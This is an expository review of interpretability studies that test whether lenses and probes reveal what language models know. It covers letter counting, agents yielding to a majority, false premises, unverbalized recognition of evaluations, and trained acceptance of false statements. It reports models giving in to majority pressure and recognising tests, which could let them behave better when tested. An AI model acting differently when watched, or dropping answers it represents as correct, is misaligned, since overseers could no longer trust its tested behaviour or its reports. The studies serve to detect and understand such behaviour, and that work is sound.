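The result shows that enough information for the ordinary label could be decoded before the late heads acted, but not that the model judged its final label to be false. If every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative", a person asked to continue the pattern might also write "negative" for the next positive review. The final answer may then be a reasonable prediction of the next token, while the middle-layer answer is what one gets by ignoring the examples.

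### Counting the letters in a word

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about a task with only one right answer. They asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers to the 10,000 questions were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and most models did little better. Gemma and Qwen usually answered "1" whatever the word, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

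Linear probes trained on the activation at the end of the word did far better. They recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including on words the model got wrong. Their accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right count and that components in the last layers then suppress it.

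The probes are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks, arguing that a probe can't memorise its answers when the test words never occur in training. This rules out memorising whole words, but the probe could still use clues such as length, because longer words tend to contain more of any letter. If an activation encodes how a word is spelled, the probe may also be able to count the occurrences of "p" itself, even if no part of the model does.

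The evidence for suppression is a chart of the logit lens, which tracks the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer}).$$

The gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct counts grows sharply in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads add about 9 percentage points to it and the final MLP adds about 8. However, the chart includes only questions the model got wrong, so the gap has to be positive at the end. It also has to be small at any layer where the lens gives both counts almost no probability. If the probability of the wrong count rose from 0.01 to 0.60 and that of the correct count from 0.01 to 0.20, the gap would grow from 0 to 0.40 even though the correct count had become twenty times as probable.

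A patching experiment gives the claim some independent support. Datta and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on a prompt with an altered word or letter and inserted activations from the original prompt. Patching one head in the final layer moved the output away from the original prompt's correct answer by 10% to 15%, on a scale where 100% means full recovery. So at least one late component seems to work against the correct count. Even so, the results establish only that a trained classifier can extract the count and that the model's answer doesn't reflect it, not that the model knew the answer.

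### Agents that yield to a majority

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) avoided some of these problems by looking for a premise instead of an answer. They study discussions between language models, in which one model often drops a correct answer after the others disagree. In their example, an agent completes a statement about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, and answers "Madrid". Three scripted agents then say "Rome", and the agent has to answer again. Nobody mentions Spain, so if the J-lens returns "Spain" as the agent begins to write "Rome", the agent still represents the premise of its original answer.

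The score is the share of layers within a set band where the premise ranks among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated entity of the same kind. Ni and Zou registered the band and their hypotheses before running the tests. They also repeated the experiment with the agent's first answer hidden from it, to check whether it was only picking up the premise from its own words.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Premise score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score |
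|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The premise scores cover only agents that gave in. With the first answer hidden, all four models represented the premise of an answer they were no longer giving. A person reading only the top ten tokens would have missed nearly all of this. When only those ten tokens counted and the first answer was visible, the score fell to 0.12 for the smaller Qwen and to zero for the other three models.

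According to Ni and Zou, the decoded word "Spain" doesn't show that the agent still believes the answer is Madrid, and their results support this in several ways. The question still mentions the Sagrada Familia, so a model may work out the country even if the country doesn't affect its answer. On average, agents that gave in also represented the premise behind the other agents' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the two Qwen models and Gemma. If representing a premise meant believing it, some of these agents might hold two incompatible beliefs, though Ni and Zou did not check whether both premises occurred in the same agent. The capital-city example is also atypical, because in three of the models no agent gave in on questions of that kind. Most of the agents that gave in were answering questions about birthplaces and universities.

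Ni and Zou also tested whether the premise could still lead to the original answer. Adding the premise's J-lens direction restored that answer in up to 41% of cases in the smaller Qwen and 19% in the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% for the direction of an unrelated entity. Adding the premise's direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama. At least in the smaller Qwen, the model can still use the premise that the lens reads.

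If a readout revealed what an agent really knew, the most common decoded answer in a group should be right more often than the most common stated one. Ni and Zou tested this in free debates between three copies of the same model. After the first round of discussion, the most common stated answer was right at least as often in all four models, for example 76% against 71% in the smaller Qwen. Decoded answers did better only in later rounds with the larger Qwen, when many agents had switched to answers that nobody had given before.

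The evidence therefore supports the claim that agreeing with the majority doesn't always remove the original premise from these agents' activations. This leaves open whether an agent has changed its mind, and it isn't clear what would count as an answer for a language model.

### A falsehood inside the question

A model's behaviour can be better evidence of what it knows than any lens. Minerva-7B went along with 18 of Davide and Collovà's 25 falsehoods when a question took them for granted. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model answered wrongly for only one to four facts, depending on the wording. It could produce most of the correct facts when asked for them, which is a good reason to say that it knew them in the everyday sense.

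Davide and Collovà describe the question as the same in all five wordings of a falsehood. However, their example of a presupposed falsehood asks for the population of a city, while the other wordings ask for the disputed fact. The model may have gone along with the falsehood because the question was about something else. If so, the difference between wordings would reflect what the model was answering more than how firmly it held the truth.

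In the 25 cases where the true word was readable, they also removed the false word's J-lens direction from a band of late-middle layers. This corrected 11 answers and made three worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. Removing the true word's direction also corrected none, although it changed 12 of the outputs.

The edit has a specific effect, but it may do little more than stop the model from saying the false word. On questions that Minerva normally answered correctly, removing the true word's direction eliminated the word from 99 of 116 answers and left the rest of the sentence almost intact. One answer said the Mona Lisa was painted "by an Italian artist named Italian painter". If removing a direction only blocks a word, the corrected answers show that the truth was the next most likely thing to say, but not that the model believed it while giving the false answer.

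Davide and Collovà's classifier showed that Minerva's activations contain information about whether a premise is false. Removing the direction that the classifier used corrected no answers, and they infer that the model doesn't act on this information. The result doesn't justify that inference, because there is no reason to expect that removing a signal of falsehood would correct answers. If anything, it should make the model accept more falsehoods.

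Another of their experiments concerns knowledge of risk. They wrote 124 pairs of prompts, one risky and one safe, that differed in only a few words. In most pairs, Minerva either answered both prompts or refused both. Lens scores for words of caution still differed between the risky and safe prompts, but after correction for multiple comparisons the difference held in only two of the twelve categories. Even in those two, the scores may reflect the few words that differed between the prompts rather than the model's recognition of a risk.

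### Recognising a test without mentioning it

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than dealing with a real user. It matters because a model that recognises safety tests may behave better in them than elsewhere. The term does not imply that the model is conscious.

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, which can miss a lot. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them spontaneously in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

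A lens might detect recognition that the model doesn't put into words. In Claude, the J-lens returned "fake" and "fictional" during some safety tests, and words such as "fraud" and "injection" when Claude read fabricated search results. Dehaene and Naccache call such readouts clear signs of covert deliberation and preliminary signs that the model monitors itself. The first description fits better than the second, because recognizing a search result as fake is a judgement about the input rather than about the model. "Fictional" may likewise describe a story-like prompt without implying anything about who wrote it or why.

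*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports readouts that look more like self-monitoring. "Damn" appeared when Claude failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, which suggests that the model detected the failure. But people write "damn" in such situations, so a model trained on their writing could associate the word with failure without having any general ability to monitor itself.

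To check a detector of unspoken test recognition, researchers need to know when the model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues got labels for this by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, while seldom mentioning tests in words. A model built to have a known property is called a *model organism*. The researchers then looked for signs of recognition in the model's activations before it wrote the symbol. They used methods fitted to the original Qwen model, which had not been trained to use the symbol this way.

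The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random prompt with the symbol above a random prompt without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. All the methods read the activation just before the model began its reasoning.

| Prompts | J-lens, Anthropic's word list | J-lens, extended word list | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
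| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens did hardly better than guessing with Anthropic's published word list. Using a longer list and also taking into account the score for words about real use raised the median to 0.717 on the same activations. The concept was therefore partly readable, and the first list contained the wrong words for detecting it.

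The 0.717 is probably too high, because it comes from the best of 22 ways to score the readouts, at the best of 11 positions, chosen on the same four sets of prompts. The BBH results are also hard to interpret. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, so a method could do well by detecting the wording of the instruction.

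The symbol is only a proxy for recognizing a test. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which is also a test. It tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen had remarked on an exam-like question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not where Qwen had been suspicious of a request's purpose (−0.09). Donnelly and colleagues show that the symbol also appears in response to explicit statements about evaluation, so it isn't tied only to exam formats. Still, the model might sometimes produce the symbol directly in response to a multiple-choice format, without representing a test. A detector that finds no recognition would then be correct, but the labels would count it as wrong.

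These experiments support using a lens to flag transcripts for closer human review, but not treating a single appearance of "fake" as proof that the model knew it was being tested.

### What a missing word can show

An auditor might hope for the opposite inference, that a model with no test-related words in its readouts hasn't recognised the test. How much such a result shows depends on how often the lens finds recognition when it is there. Let $a$ be the probability of recognition before looking, $s$ the chance that the lens detects it when present, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm. After a negative readout, the probability of recognition is

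$$\frac{a\,(1-s)}{a\,(1-s) + (1-a)(1-f)}.$$

If the scores for marked and unmarked prompts follow normal distributions of equal width, the better J-lens result, 0.717, implies that a threshold with 10% false alarms would detect about 32% of cases. If the probability of recognition was 50% beforehand, a negative readout would reduce it only to 43%. With a detector that caught 95% of cases at the same false-alarm rate, a negative readout would reduce it to 5%.

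A lens can miss a model's recognition of a test for several reasons. The concept may have no one-token name, or the researchers may have left its usual words off their list. The model may also recognise the test only later, while it reasons, which Donnelly and colleagues' definition allows for. An activation from before the reasoning starts can't show this. A lens can also miss a model's preferred answer. In early experiments, Ni and Zou told agents to report a particular multiple-choice letter regardless of their own answer. They knew from each agent's earlier answer that it preferred a different letter, and they looked for that letter in the readouts at one layer. It ranked first in none of 1,000 cases.

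That experiment is a *positive control*, a test on cases where the researcher already knows that what the method is meant to detect is present. Without one, a negative readout is very weak evidence of absence. The more closely the control resembles the case in question, the stronger that evidence is.

### Looking for disbelief in a false statement

Sutradhar and Roger used a negative readout in this way. They put false statements in Qwen3-8B's prompts to test whether the model represented them as false. At each layer in the middle band, they counted how many of the top ten J-lens tokens were words such as "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. They measured this just after the statement and again while the model answered.

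In the original model, the readouts contained an average of 0.534 such words per layer just after a false statement, compared with 0.007 after a true one. Sutradhar and Roger then applied the method to a version they had trained to treat statements in a marked part of the prompt as true. The averages were 0.013 for false statements and 0.010 for true ones, so the sign of disbelief had disappeared.

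A new lens fitted to the trained model gave the same result as the lens fitted to the original model, so it is unlikely that the original lens had stopped working because training changed the coordinates. But the trained model also produced fewer of these words for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, where it had not learned to treat statements as true. Training may therefore have weakened the sign of disbelief in general.

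Sutradhar and Roger also compared the readouts with behaviour. They challenged each model twice about 80 false statements and recorded whether it still asserted them. The original model did so in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model, whose readouts contained fewer words of disbelief, in 47%. Within the trained model, though, the readout for a statement was not correlated with how often the model kept asserting it (a correlation of 0.03). This doesn't show that the readouts are meaningless, because nearly all of them were close to zero and so varied too little to predict much. After a second stage of training, the model asserted statements less often when their readouts showed more signs of disbelief (a correlation of −0.37).

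The word list covers error and deception but not pretence. A model that was only playing along with a statement might represent "hypothetical" or "pretend", but neither is among the 15 English terms. The negative readout therefore rules out one sign of disbelief, which the same lens could detect in the original model. It can't distinguish a model that takes the statement to be true from one that has stopped evaluating it.
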